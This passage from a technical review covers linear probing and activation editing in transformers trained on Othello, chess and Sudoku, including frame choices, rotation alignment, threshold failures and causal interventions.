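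The 33% figure is random performance only if the three labels count equally, and the paper reporting it does not specify whether they did. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) describes the usual stopping point as the accuracy of always giving the most common label, which would be at least 47% in ordinary Othello positions. If the labels did not count equally, the retrained probe failed to learn even how common each label is, so its score is weaker evidence about the activations.

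Suppose that the deletion did remove everything a linear probe could read. This still doesn't prove that there was only one copy. Let S be +1 for mine and −1 for theirs, and suppose that the model writes it along two perpendicular directions, with independent noise of equal size:

x = (S + n₁, S + n₂)

S can be recovered from either number alone, so there are two copies of it. But the best linear probe adds the two numbers, and deleting its direction leaves only n₁ − n₂, which contains no information about S, so one round of deletion removes both copies.

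Conversely, a single variable can take more than one round of deletion to remove. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* that the number of rounds depends on the coordinates. Let S now be a random number whose sign is the label, and N an unrelated random number of the same spread. If the activations are (S, N), one deletion removes S. If they are (S + N, N), the best probe subtracts the second number from the first. Deleting that direction leaves a multiple of S + 2N, which still partly predicts the label, so a second round is needed even though both sets of activations contain the same information.

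Jin and colleagues also simulated an angle, encoded by its sine and cosine, and applied a stopping rule from an earlier study of video models. In the plain coordinates, the procedure stopped after one successful probe in all 20 runs. After the same kind of mixing, it averaged 5.75 successful probes, even with a cap of eight. Researchers therefore cannot determine how many copies of a variable a network holds by counting rounds.

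The Othello test supports the narrower conclusion that no other linear copy of the relative board seems to survive the deletion at that layer and position. This fits the success of the vector edits, which would work less well if later layers could use a copy that the edit had missed.

The deletion test would also miss a copy of the board in another frame. If the model stored fixed colours along separate directions, a linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" could not use them, because converting between fixed and relative colours in either direction requires an exclusive-or with the player to move, which a linear probe cannot compute. Such a copy is unlikely because linear black/white probes score poorly, but the deletion test provides no evidence either way.

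### One model trained on several games

Probe directions can also be compared between games. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained transformers of Othello-GPT's size on games from two rule sets at once. Besides classic Othello, they used three variants:

- NoMidFlip has the same start and the same test for legal moves, but a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. The games therefore differ only when a move traps three or more discs in one line.
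- DelFlank starts with the discs spread out. A player may move next to any of their own discs, and trapped discs vanish from the board instead of flipping.
- Iago has the rules of classic Othello but shuffles which token stands for which square.

The mixed models were trained on 20 million games of each kind and predicted legal moves almost as well as models trained on a single rule set. For each rule set, the researchers trained linear probes with relative labels on the mixed models' activations. This let them compare, for example, the direction for "mine" on c3 in the classic game with the direction for "mine" on c3 in NoMidFlip.

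Matching probe directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 between classic Othello and NoMidFlip in the early and late layers, and about 0.67 between classic Othello and DelFlank. To test whether the probes were interchangeable, Chawla and colleagues edited the model's representation of the board in one game by adding directions from the other game's probe. These edits changed the model's moves nearly as well as edits with the game's own probe, even for DelFlank. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.67 still has a large component along the intended direction, and the orthogonal component apparently does little harm. However, the edits were strong and covered all eight layers, which could hide smaller differences between the games.

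### Where the games diverge

Many move sequences are legal in both classic Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. For these sequences, the best prediction is a weighted mixture of the legal moves in the two games. Chawla and colleagues trained a probe to estimate the probability that a sequence came from each game. The probe did no better in layers 1 to 4 than one given only the list of moves, but it was about 90% accurate from layer 5 on.

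Layer 5 also stood out when a vector pointing from "classic" to "NoMidFlip" was added to the activations. This shifted the predictions towards NoMidFlip moves at that layer, but had little effect at earlier or later ones. The two games' board directions diverged at about the same depth, and differed most for the squares where the games were most likely to disagree. The probability that a square differed between the games explained 35% of the variation in the directions' similarity at layer 5, 73% at layer 6 and 95% at layer 8. The directions for "empty" stayed nearly identical, as expected, because a filled square stays filled in both games.

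The two sets of board directions are interchangeable for editing, yet they decode different boards on ambiguous sequences. The layer 5 intervention also changed the model's moves without making the NoMidFlip board any easier to decode in later layers. These results are puzzling, and Chawla and colleagues suggest that nonlinear mechanisms may be involved.

DelFlank diverges from the classic game earlier. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be legal under both rule sets at move 10. Adding a vector towards DelFlank had a strong effect in the first few layers and essentially none at layer 5. On sequences that were legal in both games, the DelFlank probe was only 67% accurate at layer 5, compared with about 99% for the classic probe. Steering the model towards DelFlank at layer 1 raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy to 77%. The depth at which a model separates two games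 thus seems to depend on how soon the moves reveal which game is being played, though this evidence comes from only one training run per model.

### A board that has been rotated

The cosine similarity between matching probe directions for Classic Othello and Iago was about 0.03, no higher than for random vectors, even though the two have the same boards and rules. From this number alone, a researcher would conclude that the model had learned two unrelated representations.

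Chawla and colleagues then used the orthogonal Procrustes method to find the rotation (with reflections allowed) that brought one set of directions as close as possible to the other. Such a transformation preserves every length and angle, so it cannot change how the directions within a set relate to one another. Rotation raised the similarity to 0.98, which means the angles among the 192 directions were almost the same in the two games. For DelFlank, rotation raised the similarity from 0.67 to above 0.90 in most layers.

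A rotation of 512 dimensions has 130,816 adjustable numbers, more than the 98,304 weights it has to match, so some success is guaranteed. Even with randomly shuffled probe weights, the best rotation reached 0.68. The relevant baseline for Iago is therefore 0.68 rather than 0.03, and the result is impressive because it is far above that baseline.

In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers estimated a single rotation from pairs of classic and Iago activations, pooling all layers and positions. They then gave the mixed model new classic sequences, applied the rotation at one layer, and checked whether the model predicted the corresponding Iago moves. Their score is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for spreading the probability evenly over all moves. Without the rotation, the score was about −2.9, so the model was confidently wrong. When they applied the rotation at any one of the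 first seven layers, the score was close to the model's normal score on Iago.

The rotation failed at layer 8. It worked for the first prediction in a game but got worse as the game went on. Chawla and colleagues give two reasons, and the more important seems to be that the pooled rotation probably fits the last layer less well. The rest of the network may correct small alignment errors in earlier layers, but no layers come after layer 8 to correct them. Their other reason is that a rotation after the last layer can only relabel the output, because the model has already done its computation in the classic coordinates. This can't be the whole explanation, because if the two final states differed by that rotation, the output would be correct however the model had arrived there.

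The successful rotation does not show that the model has one shared board, because the model might have two with the same internal geometry, as the researchers acknowledge. The near-zero similarity before rotation does not distinguish these cases either, because the boards could occupy separate parts of the residual stream or share one part with the squares arranged differently.

### When a probe does not transfer

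An earlier study shows that a difference in coordinates can look like a missing representation. In *mOthello*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024) trained models on Othello games written in several artificial languages, each with its own set of tokens for the moves. They then trained a probe on games in one language and tested it on another. The probe was 53% accurate when the two languages shared no tokens, not much better than always answering "empty", and 97% accurate when they shared four. They concluded that the models without shared tokens had not learned a language-neutral representation.

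Hua and colleagues' result shows that the two languages did not use the same coordinates, and interventions confirmed it. Edits with the other language's probe left an average of 2.75 errors, about as many as no edit, while edits with the matching probe left 0.28. But Hua and colleagues did not try a rotation, and the Iago experiment suggests that their models may also have had matching boards in different coordinates.

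The researchers did notice a simple case of this problem. Some probes transferred to another language with every disc's colour reversed and almost everything else correct. The researchers reasonably counted these as successes, since swapping black and white loses no information. The labels may have caused the reversal, because nonlinear probes for black and white probably combine a relative board with whose turn it is. If such a probe gets the turn wrong in the new language, it gets every colour wrong even though the relative board transfers perfectly. Relative labels would avoid this, although nobody has tested the explanation. Similarly, Nanda's probe for Black's turns had needed its colours swapped to work on White's.

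Swapping two colours is a single binary choice, so if a swap makes a failed probe work, the improvement is unlikely to be a coincidence. A full rotation has many free parameters, so a researcher needs to fit it on some examples, test it on others, and compare it with a random baseline. Rotations can also help probes transfer between separately trained language models. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) aligned pairs of such models using 600 unlabelled passages and found that probes transferred better with a rotation than with a less constrained linear map. It also cautions that better alignment does not necessarily mean better probe transfer.

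A probe can be inaccurate even when its coordinates are right. The DelFlank probe reads DelFlank games accurately, so its directions are right for that model. Its 67% accuracy on sequences shared with classic Othello more likely means that the model represents the classic board there and has mostly stopped representing the DelFlank board.

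## Chess models probed with fixed colour labels

Relative labels worked much better than fixed colours on Othello-GPT. Chess is a good test of whether they are the right choice for any two-player game, because its players also alternate. Some researchers have probed chess models with fixed colours and still got high scores.

### A separate set of probes for each player

Karvonen (2024), in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, suspected that the championship Othello model had done poorly because it had too little training data, so he turned to chess, which offered millions of games. He trained transformers with 8 and 16 layers on game records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", one character at a time. The models played legal moves more than 99% of the time.

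His linear probes classified each square as blank or as one of six piece types in white or black, giving 13 classes. One set of 64 probes read the activations at every dot, where the model is about to predict White's move. Another set read them at the space after each White move, where Black's move comes next. In the example above, White's probes read at the dots after "1" and "2", and Black's at the space after "e4".

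Karvonen calls these "mine" and "theirs" probes, although the classes are fixed colours. Both descriptions are correct because the two frames agree within either set, as they did in Nanda's separate Othello probes for each player's turns. In the later paper, *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, the best probes classified 99.1% of squares correctly for the 8-layer model and 99.6% for the 16-layer model, compared with about 75% for probes on untrained copies.

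We cannot tell from these scores which frame the model uses, because each probe covered only one player's turns. The evidence comes from a brief note at the end of the original post, where Karvonen reports training a linear probe with white and black labels on every move. That probe was only 86% accurate, while the post's probes for a single player's turns scored between 98.0% and 99.2%. He concluded that the model represents the board in relative terms, perhaps because it learns one procedure for choosing both players' moves.

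On a board with 24 pieces, a probe that identified every piece type and every empty square but assigned colours at random would score 81%, so the 86% reflects some information about colour. Some of the difference could come from location alone, since a king on e1 is nearly always white. The frame may not account for the whole gap between 86% and 98% either. In this text format, the probed character changes with the turn, so a single probe for all moves has to work on both dots and spaces. Running White's probes on Black's turns, as Nanda did with the two players in Othello, would test the frame more directly by showing whether the colours come out swapped.

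### Fixed colours on every move

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, probed chess models using fixed colour labels on both players' turns. They trained 24 models, each with 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 numbers, on six collections of games. Their notation gives the start and end squares of each move, such as "e2e4", with one token per square and a third token for pawn promotions. The linear probes used the same 13 classes as Karvonen's, but read the final layer at the last token of every move.

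For half of the models, they trained the probe afterwards, with the model frozen. For the other half, they trained the probe and the model together, so that training also pushed the model to make the board linearly readable. These are the percentages of squares classified correctly in the models trained on ordinary next-token prediction. "Pieces" counts only squares that hold a piece or that the probe predicts hold one:

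| Training games | Frozen, all squares | Frozen, pieces | Joint, all squares | Joint, pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 84.2 | 60.1 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| 2 million random | 91.8 | 78.6 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| 10 million random | 95.5 | 88.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 500,000 high-quality | 90.1 | 74.7 | 98.8 | 96.8 |
| 8 million by chess engines | 96.4 | 88.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 16 million human | 97.0 | 91.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

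Balogh and Jelasity describe their probes' accuracies as comparable to Karvonen's and in some cases better, while noting that absolute labels are harder for probes to learn according to the Othello work. Only their jointly trained probes are more accurate than his. The last row uses the same collection of human games as Karvonen's paper, and its frozen probe misclassifies about 1.9 squares per board, compared with 0.3 to 0.6 for his. If errors were independent, it would get a whole board right about 14% of the time, compared with 56% to 77% for his.

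A probe trained on a frozen model tests what the model learned from predicting moves. Joint training also rewards the model for storing the board in fixed colours, so the jointly trained probe's 100% score shows that a model can use this frame, but is not evidence that a chess model would use it when trained only to predict moves.

Even so, 97% accuracy from a frozen linear probe is far above what fixed colour labels achieved in Othello. Empty squares raise the frozen probes' overall accuracy, especially late in the game, when most of the board is empty and accuracy on pieces falls. Giving the pieces more weight in training helped only slightly. But the probe correctly identifies both the type and colour of the piece on 91.8% of occupied squares, while the best linear black/white probe on Othello-GPT did little better than chance on disc colours.

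### Why the frame may matter less in chess

One likely reason is that chess pieces never change colour. This explanation follows from the rules of chess, but none of these studies tests it. A black pawn that starts on e7 stays black wherever it goes, so a model can copy its colour from square to square along with its type. Even more simply, a model can assign the piece on most occupied squares to whoever last moved there or, if nobody has, to the player who started there. This rule is unreliable in Othello because later moves can flip a disc's colour.

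This also means that a high score for piece colour may be less impressive in chess. A predictor given only which player last moved to each square would get most colours right without any information about how pieces move. In Garg's terms, the floor for colour is probably high, and a comparison with random weights does not measure it.

Fixed colours are also useful to a chess model. Othello's rules treat both players alike, but in chess white pawns move up the board and black pawns move down it. To find legal moves, a chess model needs to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's, and it needs either the fixed colour or the turn to determine which way a pawn moves. It might store both relative and fixed colour, in which case linear probes would succeed with either label. Karvonen's 86% suggests that his model did not fully do this.

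The difference between that 86% and Balogh and Jelasity's 97% has no clear explanation, because the models also differ in size, notation and layer probed. Balogh and Jelasity report no relative-label probes on their own models, so their results don't show how much the fixed colour labels lowered probe accuracy.

### Which token to read

In Othello-GPT each move is one token, so it is obvious where to probe. A chess move takes several tokens, so researchers have to choose where to probe. After "e2" in "e2e4", for example, the player has chosen a pawn but not yet moved it. Balogh and Jelasity probe only at the end of each move because the model should have updated its board by then.

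In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained separate probes for five kinds of token: White's start square, White's end square, Black's start square, Black's end square, and promotions by either player. They used fixed colours rather than a relative frame because, they argue, White's and Black's strategies are very different.

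Using fixed colour labels probably made little difference. Except for promotions, each probe covers only one point in the cycle of turns, so the player to move is the same in every position it covers, and fixed and relative labels again name the same classes. A paper can therefore report fixed colours and good linear probes without providing any evidence about the model's frame. Readers have to check which positions each probe covered to tell whether the results provide such evidence.

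Davis and colleagues' probes peaked at 95%, below the 97% that Balogh and Jelasity got with one probe for both players. The models and positions differ too much for the comparison to be informative, and Davis and colleagues took their training positions from the ends of games. The gap therefore doesn't show that removing the turn makes probing harder, which is implausible anyway.

The token can also contain part of the answer. In Karvonen's notation, a move that gives check ends with a plus sign. A probe for whether the player to move is in check could therefore succeed right after the plus sign by detecting it, without using any information about the board. *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check* studies features that detect check in a chess model and groups the characters of each game by their place in the notation, which makes such shortcuts easier to spot.

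### Whether the decoded board affects the moves

Balogh and Jelasity built their chess models mainly to test whether the models follow the rules. An adversary played legal moves as White and tried to make the model reply with an illegal one. The strongest adversary looked one step ahead and chose the move after which the model gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. It succeeded in 97% of games against the model trained on 10 million random games.

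Another adversary chose the White move that made the probe's board most inaccurate. It succeeded in 54% of games against the same model, less often than an adversary that played random legal moves (67%). If the model used the probe's board to choose its moves, it should also have worked well. Even when this adversary succeeded, the decoded board rarely explained the error. In models trained on the largest collections, only 2% to 19% of the illegal moves would have been legal on that board.

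Joint training gave a similar result. It made the board almost perfectly readable, but the model trained on human games played legal moves 99.8% of the time with or without the joint probe, and the adversaries were about as successful. Balogh and Jelasity also calculated which direction of change in the final activations would improve the decoded board and which would improve the next prediction. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in every model. They conclude that the decoded boards have no causal role in most of the models' predictions.

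This conclusion seems too strong as a general claim about the board, because all of these tests used probes on the final layer. By then the model has already chosen a move, and only the output step remains. The model could depend on the board in the middle layers even if the last layer no longer uses it. When the model plays an illegal move but the decoded board is correct, the error could also come from working out the legal moves.

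Karvonen's interventions support this reading. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* took a piece the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on its square, such as "my pawn" on c2. If the edit works, the model should play as if the piece were gone. Over 5,000 positions, the edit raised the share of moves that were legal on the board without the piece from 40.5% to 92.0% for the 16-layer model and from 41.0% to 90.4% for the 8-layer model. When Karvonen edited only one layer of the 8-layer model, the share was 85.5% for the best middle layer but only 42.5% for the last layer.

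An edit might pass this test only by discouraging the model from moving the deleted piece. However, the edited models also made more moves that were illegal on the original board, which the paper attributes to pieces moving onto squares that were still occupied there. This would be expected if the model treated the deleted piece's square as empty. As a side effect, deleting the c2 pawn also made the probe's reading of the other pawns less distinct.

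### Edits from probes and from autoencoders

Davis and colleagues ran a similar test on a much larger scale and compared linear probes with sparse autoencoders, which learn their features without labels. Their chess model had 12 layers and learned from 94 million human games. For each layer, they trained an autoencoder that rewrote the 768 numbers of the residual stream as 12,288 features, with only about 14 active at a time.

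For each position, they found the square the model rated most likely as its next token and tried to delete the piece on it by adding a vector to the residual stream, as in the Othello edits. The vector was half as long as the normalised activation, and they tried three directions for it. The first was the negative of an ordinary linear probe's direction. The second came from the weights of a linear probe trained on the autoencoder's features, translated back into the residual stream. The third came from comparing the average features of positions with and without the piece.

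They then added up the probability that the model gave to legal tokens on the edited board. The average over nearly 500,000 interventions was 88.8% with ordinary probes and about 41% with either autoencoder method. The unedited model also scores 41.0%, because it already gives some probability to moves by other pieces, so the autoencoder edits had almost no effect. The abstract calls these averages success rates of 88% and 41%, but they measure probability, not the share of edits that worked.

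The direction of the probe's edit matters as well as its size. A random vector of the same length left the model's top choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, compared with 0.05% for the probe's vector. In one example, an edit to four squares at once swapped two black pawns so that White's e4 pawn could no longer move. Before the edit, the model gave 76% of its probability to capturing with that pawn. Afterward, it gave 76% to moving the d2 pawn.

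Davis and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders split the activations in ways that are efficient for reconstruction but do not match pieces, colours and squares. Probes on autoencoder features were also less accurate, peaking at 88% against 95% for ordinary probes. Learning without labels avoids choosing a frame in advance, but here the resulting features were less useful for editing the board than directions learned from human labels. The autoencoders might have done better with a different edit strength.

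In an earlier version of the study, Davis and colleagues found that edits worked best between layers 3 and 7, although probe accuracy peaked at layers 7 and 8. The layer with the most accurate probe is therefore not necessarily the best one to edit. In the same version, they also trained separate probes for piece type and colour, and found that the direction for, say, a white knight on a given square was close to the sum of the directions for "knight" and "white" on that square. Changing the frame would affect only the colour part of such a sum, because piece type does not depend on whose turn it is.

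## A Sudoku model probed by cell, by candidate and by row, column and box

Sudoku has only one player, so a probe's labels can't depend on whose turn it is, but a researcher still has to decide which parts of the grid to label. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) tried the obvious choice, the cell, and their linear probes got about one digit in five wrong. On the same activations, probes that predicted which digits were present in each row, column and box made almost no mistakes.

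### A transformer trained on a solver's work

A Sudoku grid has 81 cells in nine rows and nine columns, divided into nine three-by-three boxes. The puzzle supplies some digits as clues, and the solver fills in the rest so that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. Sudoku players often call these 27 groups "units", and Kniazev and Fijalkow call them "substructures". A digit is a candidate for an empty cell if it does not appear in that cell's row, column or box.

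The training data came from a program that solves puzzles step by step. It first fills any cell that has only one candidate, then looks for a digit that has only one possible place in a row, column or box. If neither rule applies, it guesses a digit in a cell with as few candidates as possible, and undoes the guess if it leads to a contradiction. Each training sequence lists the clues, an end marker, and then the program's placements, guesses and backtracking steps. Each placement token stands for one digit in one cell, such as 9 in row 3, column 5, so there are 729 placement tokens.

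The model has 8 layers and a residual stream of 576 numbers. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained it on 2.7 million puzzles with the ordinary next-token loss, and it completely solved 97.5% of 150,000 new ones. The design follows *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (2025), which reached 99% with a special loss function.

Their probes read the residual stream at the marker that ends the clues, when the model has received the whole puzzle but hasn't placed any digits. The researchers trained the probes on 5,120 puzzles and tested them on another 1,280.

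### Three descriptions of the same grid

The cell probes predict which digit is in a given cell. They leave out empty cells, so each probe is trained only on puzzles where its cell holds a clue, and it chooses among nine digits. Random guessing would score 11%. If "empty" were a tenth answer, a probe could score about 70% by always giving it, so 80% would be a poor result.

When the cell probes did not work well enough, the researchers probed for candidates, because human solvers find tracking them very helpful. Each candidate probe predicts whether a particular digit could still go in a particular empty cell. Last, the researchers tried unit probes, which each predict whether a particular digit is already present in a particular row, column or box.

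| Target | Number of probes | Answers | Share of puzzles each probe can use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit in a filled cell | 81 | nine digits | about 30% | about 80% correct at best |
| Candidate for an empty cell | 729 | yes or no | about 70% | perfect in layers 4 to 6 |
| Digit present in a unit | 243 | yes or no | all | perfect in the middle layers |

The shares in the table follow from the number of clues. According to OpenML (2022), most puzzles in the collection of 3 million have between 23 and 26 clues.

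A small example shows why the candidate probes can succeed where the cell probes fail. Write r1c1 for the cell in row 1, column 1. For the digit 5, let R be 1 if row 1 contains a 5 and 0 if not, and define C and B in the same way for column 1 and the top left box. If r1c1 is empty, 5 is a candidate exactly when

½ − (R + C + B) > 0

This is a weighted sum, so a linear probe can read candidates from any model that stores R, C and B along directions. Now suppose that r1c1 is filled and that R, C and B are all 1. The cell may contain a 5, but R, C and B would also all be 1 if r1c1 held another digit and there were 5s at r1c7 (same row), r8c1 (same column) and r2c2 (same box).

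We can estimate how well a predictor would do if it knew only these facts and guessed among the digits present in all three units. With about 24 or 25 clues, any other cell is filled about 29% of the time. A wrong digit has one place in the box in the finished grid, and half the time this place is also in the cell's own row or column. Two clues are then enough to put the digit in all three units, and otherwise it takes three. The probability for each wrong digit is therefore

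½ × (0.29² + 0.29³) ≈ 0.055

On average, 0.44 of the eight wrong digits rival the correct one. Choosing at random among the correct digit and its rivals would be right about 80% of the time, which is where the cell probes level off. This estimate assumes that clues are placed at random, and a linear probe might break some ties with information from other units. Still, reaching the cell probes' score seems to require little or no memory of which digit is in which cell.

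### The angles between candidate probes

The idea of probing by row, column and box came from the candidate probes. Kniazev and Fijalkow compared the weight vectors of probes for the same digit in different cells and found that their cosine similarity depended on which of these units the cells shared, at about 0.33 for one shared unit and 0.65 for two.

The formula above predicts nearly this. If the model stores "5 in row 1", "5 in column 1" and so on along perpendicular directions of equal length, the candidate probe for 5 in r1c1 should be minus the sum of the directions for 5 in row 1, column 1 and box 1. Two such sums have a cosine similarity of 1/3 if they share one direction and 2/3 if they share two.

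However, a model that stored every clue separately would give nearly the same two numbers. Its candidate probe for r1c1 would have to check the 20 other cells in the three units for a 5. Two cells that share only a row have 7 of those 20 cells in common, which gives a similarity of 0.35, and two that share a row and a box have 13 in common, which gives 0.65. The two accounts differ much more for cells that share no unit but lie in the same horizontal band of three boxes, since these have 6 of the 20 in common:

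| Two cells share | Predicted, one direction per unit and digit | Predicted, one direction per clue | Measured at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row and box | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Row only | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Box only | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Band, but no unit | 0 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Neither unit, band nor stack | 0 | 0.10 | −0.02 |

A stack is a vertical column of three boxes. The clue-by-clue prediction makes the simplifying assumption that all 20 cells have equal weight. Even so, the low similarities in the last two rows are better evidence for storage by unit than the values of 0.33 and 0.65. The pattern is less clear at layer 3, where the similarity is 0.56 for cells that share only a box and 0.24 for cells in the same stack, so the model may still be assembling the units at that layer.

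### Edits, attention heads and single neurons

To test whether the model uses the unit directions, Kniazev and Fijalkow edited the activations along them and measured the effect on the placement the model had ranked first. Before the edit, this placement's logit (the score that goes into the softmax) averaged 16.8. Editing at layer 4 lowered it by about 25 and changed the model's first choice in more than 99% of cases.

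The large drop leaves little doubt that the edit affects the output, but a changed first choice is weak evidence that the edit did only what the probe's label implies. Edits at the earliest layers also changed the first choice in at least 95% of cases, although the unit probes become near-perfect only at layer 4. After the layer 4 edit, the new first choice was a valid placement on the original grid 73% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that their causal evidence for these directions comes from a single editing method.

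The model's attention heads provide evidence that doesn't depend on any probe. Several heads in the middle layers attend mostly to clues in particular rows, columns or boxes. They lower the scores for digits already present there and raise those for missing digits. Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced the output of a head that covers columns 4 to 6 with its average over many puzzles. The logits of illegal placements in those columns rose by 1.43, while those in a comparison group of columns fell by 0.17. They found the same effect for a head covering rows 7 to 9 and one covering the central box.

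Cell-level structure reappears in the last layer, where the MLP contains 91 neurons that each respond when one particular cell has a single candidate left. Every cell has one or two of these neurons. Each neuron raises the scores of all nine digits in its cell by about the same amount, roughly 3 logits. It doesn't need to distinguish the correct digit, because in 98.8% of these cases that digit already ranks first among the nine before the neuron acts.

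The researchers also tested positions with two such cells. Replacing the activation of one cell's neuron with its average lowered the logit for the correct placement there by 11.4 and slightly raised the logit for the other cell's placement. So the model tracks digits by unit but uses a separate signal for each cell to decide where to play next. Probes for whether a cell is filled were also perfect in the middle layers. The earlier cell probes tested only one fact about each cell, so their results do not show that the model has no representation of cells.

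### A good direction with a bad threshold

Kniazev and Fijalkow trained all of these probes at the marker, before the model had placed anything. They then applied the unit probes, unchanged, to every later position in the solution. Exact-match accuracy, which counts a set of yes/no answers as correct only if every answer is right, fell towards zero as the grid filled up. A researcher looking only at this measure would conclude that the model's representation of the board degrades as it solves the puzzle.

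Exact match is a harsh measure, since a probe that is right on 99% of single answers gets 243 of them all right only 9% of the time (if errors are independent). But here the failure had another cause. A logistic probe computes

probability = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activation vector, w is the probe's direction, b is a fixed number called the bias, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The probe answers "yes" if w · h + b is above zero, so b sets the threshold.

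Suppose the probe detects missing digits. At the marker, missing digits score between 2 and 4 and present ones between −4 and −2, so a threshold of zero separates them perfectly. If all the scores later rise by 5, present digits score between 1 and 3 and missing ones between 7 and 9. With its threshold still at zero, the probe now classifies every digit as missing, although a threshold of 5 would still separate the two groups.

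AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023) point out in *The curious case of the test set AUROC* that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the ROC curve unchanged, so a model can keep a good AUC while its old threshold stops working. This happened with the Sudoku model's unit probes, whose AUC stayed at about 1.0 throughout the solution for layers 4 to 7 and dipped only to about 0.98 for layer 8.

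Kniazev and Fijalkow attribute the fall in accuracy to the biases that the probes learned on sparse grids. In any unit, the number of missing digits equals the number of empty cells, so about 70% of digits are missing at the marker and none at the end. But this change in proportions can't be the whole explanation. The scores must also have moved, because otherwise the old threshold would still have separated missing digits from present ones. Near the end of the solution, the mean squared error of the layer 8 probes approaches 1, its maximum, which means that they give the wrong answer a probability close to 1 nearly every time. Since almost every digit is present by then, they must be classifying present digits as missing, as in the example.

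AUC can also be misleading. The cell probes had an average AUC of 0.983, even though they got about a fifth of the digits wrong. A randomly chosen wrong digit rarely scores higher than the correct one, but each cell has eight wrong digits, and the prediction is wrong if any of them does.

*Have I Seen Enough?* (Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin, 2026) reports a similar threshold failure in a video-language model. Its probe predicts whether the model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. On a new benchmark, the unchanged probe had an AUC of 0.748 but an accuracy of only 13.8%, because it classified 99% of the clips as ready. The paper describes the failure as "a threshold, not a direction". A new threshold raised accuracy to 86.8%, but always answering "not ready" would have scored 86.9%, since only 13.1% of the clips were ready. The AUC is better evidence that the direction carried over,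 though it is far below the near-perfect value in Sudoku.

A new threshold doesn't correct every problem with a readout either. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) tested readouts of whether a prompt contains the evidence needed to answer a question. Refitting the threshold closed much of the gap between differently trained readouts, but those trained to tell evidence from irrelevant sentences still did better than those trained only to compare prompts with and without the evidence.

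### Do the rules determine the representation?

Kniazev and Fijalkow conclude that the geometry of the model's representation follows the puzzle's constraints more than its surface layout. The probe scores alone overstate the evidence for this, because the cell and unit probes also differ in number of classes, weights and training puzzles. A cell probe predicts one of nine digits, and its 9 × 576 = 5,184 weights are trained on only the roughly 1,500 puzzles in which its cell is filled. A unit probe makes one yes/no prediction, and its 576 weights are trained on all 5,120 puzzles.

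However, the digit in a cell is the easiest of the three targets to find in the input, since a single clue token specifies both the cell and the digit. Limited space in the residual stream does not explain the cell probe's failure either. Suppose that each clue added its own random direction of length 1 to the 576 numbers. When a probe tested for one clue, the other 24 or so would add noise of about 0.2 to its score. The correct digit would score about 1 and the wrong ones about 0, so a probe using the correct directions would be right more than 99% of the time. The simplest readout for a digit in a unit would add up nine of these directions, which would increase the noise to about 0.6. The cell probe would therefore do better than the unit probe on a plain sum of the clues. In the trained model the unit probe does better, which suggests that training reorganised the information.

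The result also covers only one position in the sequence, the marker. The cell probes show that the digits are hard to read there, but later layers can still use attention to retrieve them from the clue tokens. A probe at each clue's own position could well find the digit and its cell.

A cleaner test of the unit would keep the target's other features fixed. For example, researchers could probe for whether a digit appears on one of the grid's long diagonals. Like a row, a diagonal has nine cells, and the question is still yes or no, but ordinary Sudoku has no rule about diagonals. If the constraints shape the representation, linear probes should do worse on diagonals than on rows. They should do better on diagonals if the model is trained on the Sudoku variant in which each diagonal must also contain every digit once.

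There is also a rival explanation, that the model keeps whatever it needs to predict the next token. In Sudoku this is hard to separate from the constraints. Take two grids that are identical except in four cells:

| Cell | Grid A | Grid B |
|---|---|---|
| r1c1 | 5 | 7 |
| r1c4 | 7 | 5 |
| r2c1 | 7 | 5 |
| r2c4 | 5 | 7 |

In both grids, rows 1 and 2, columns 1 and 4, and the first two boxes each contain a 5 and a 7. Every empty cell therefore has the same candidates in both, and every correct way of finishing one grid also finishes the other. A model trained to continue the solution can't improve its predictions by storing which grid it was given.

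*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) found signs of this kind of economy in Othello. The researchers further trained a move-prediction model to output the full board. The boards it produced were often wrong, but their legal moves frequently matched those on the true board. Models across five types of network also treated different boards more alike when those boards allowed the same next moves.

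The idea that a model keeps the information its later predictions depend on would also explain why individual squares are so easy to read in Othello-GPT, even though Othello's rules act on lines of discs. Any disc might later flip or help to trap others, so its owner still matters. In Sudoku, by contrast, the digit in a filled cell affects the rest of the solution only through its row, column and box.

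One preliminary example suggests that the direction found by the probe may track whether the Sudoku model should place a digit now, which usually coincides with whether the digit is missing from the unit. The model guessed 5 in row 6, column 7, reached a contradiction and took the guess back. When it was about to guess again, the probe for column 7 indicated that 5 was unavailable, although the column no longer contained a 5. After the model placed a 1 in the cell instead, the probe indicated that 5 was available again.

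## Positions, places and numbers as continuous or discrete targets

The probes for Othello, chess and Sudoku predicted one of a few categories. Other variables, such as an object's position or the size of a number, are naturally continuous. A researcher can train a regression probe to predict the value itself, or divide the range into categories and train a classifier. This choice can determine whether an edit to the activations works and how precise the model's representation seems.

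### Moving discs seen through a row of pixels

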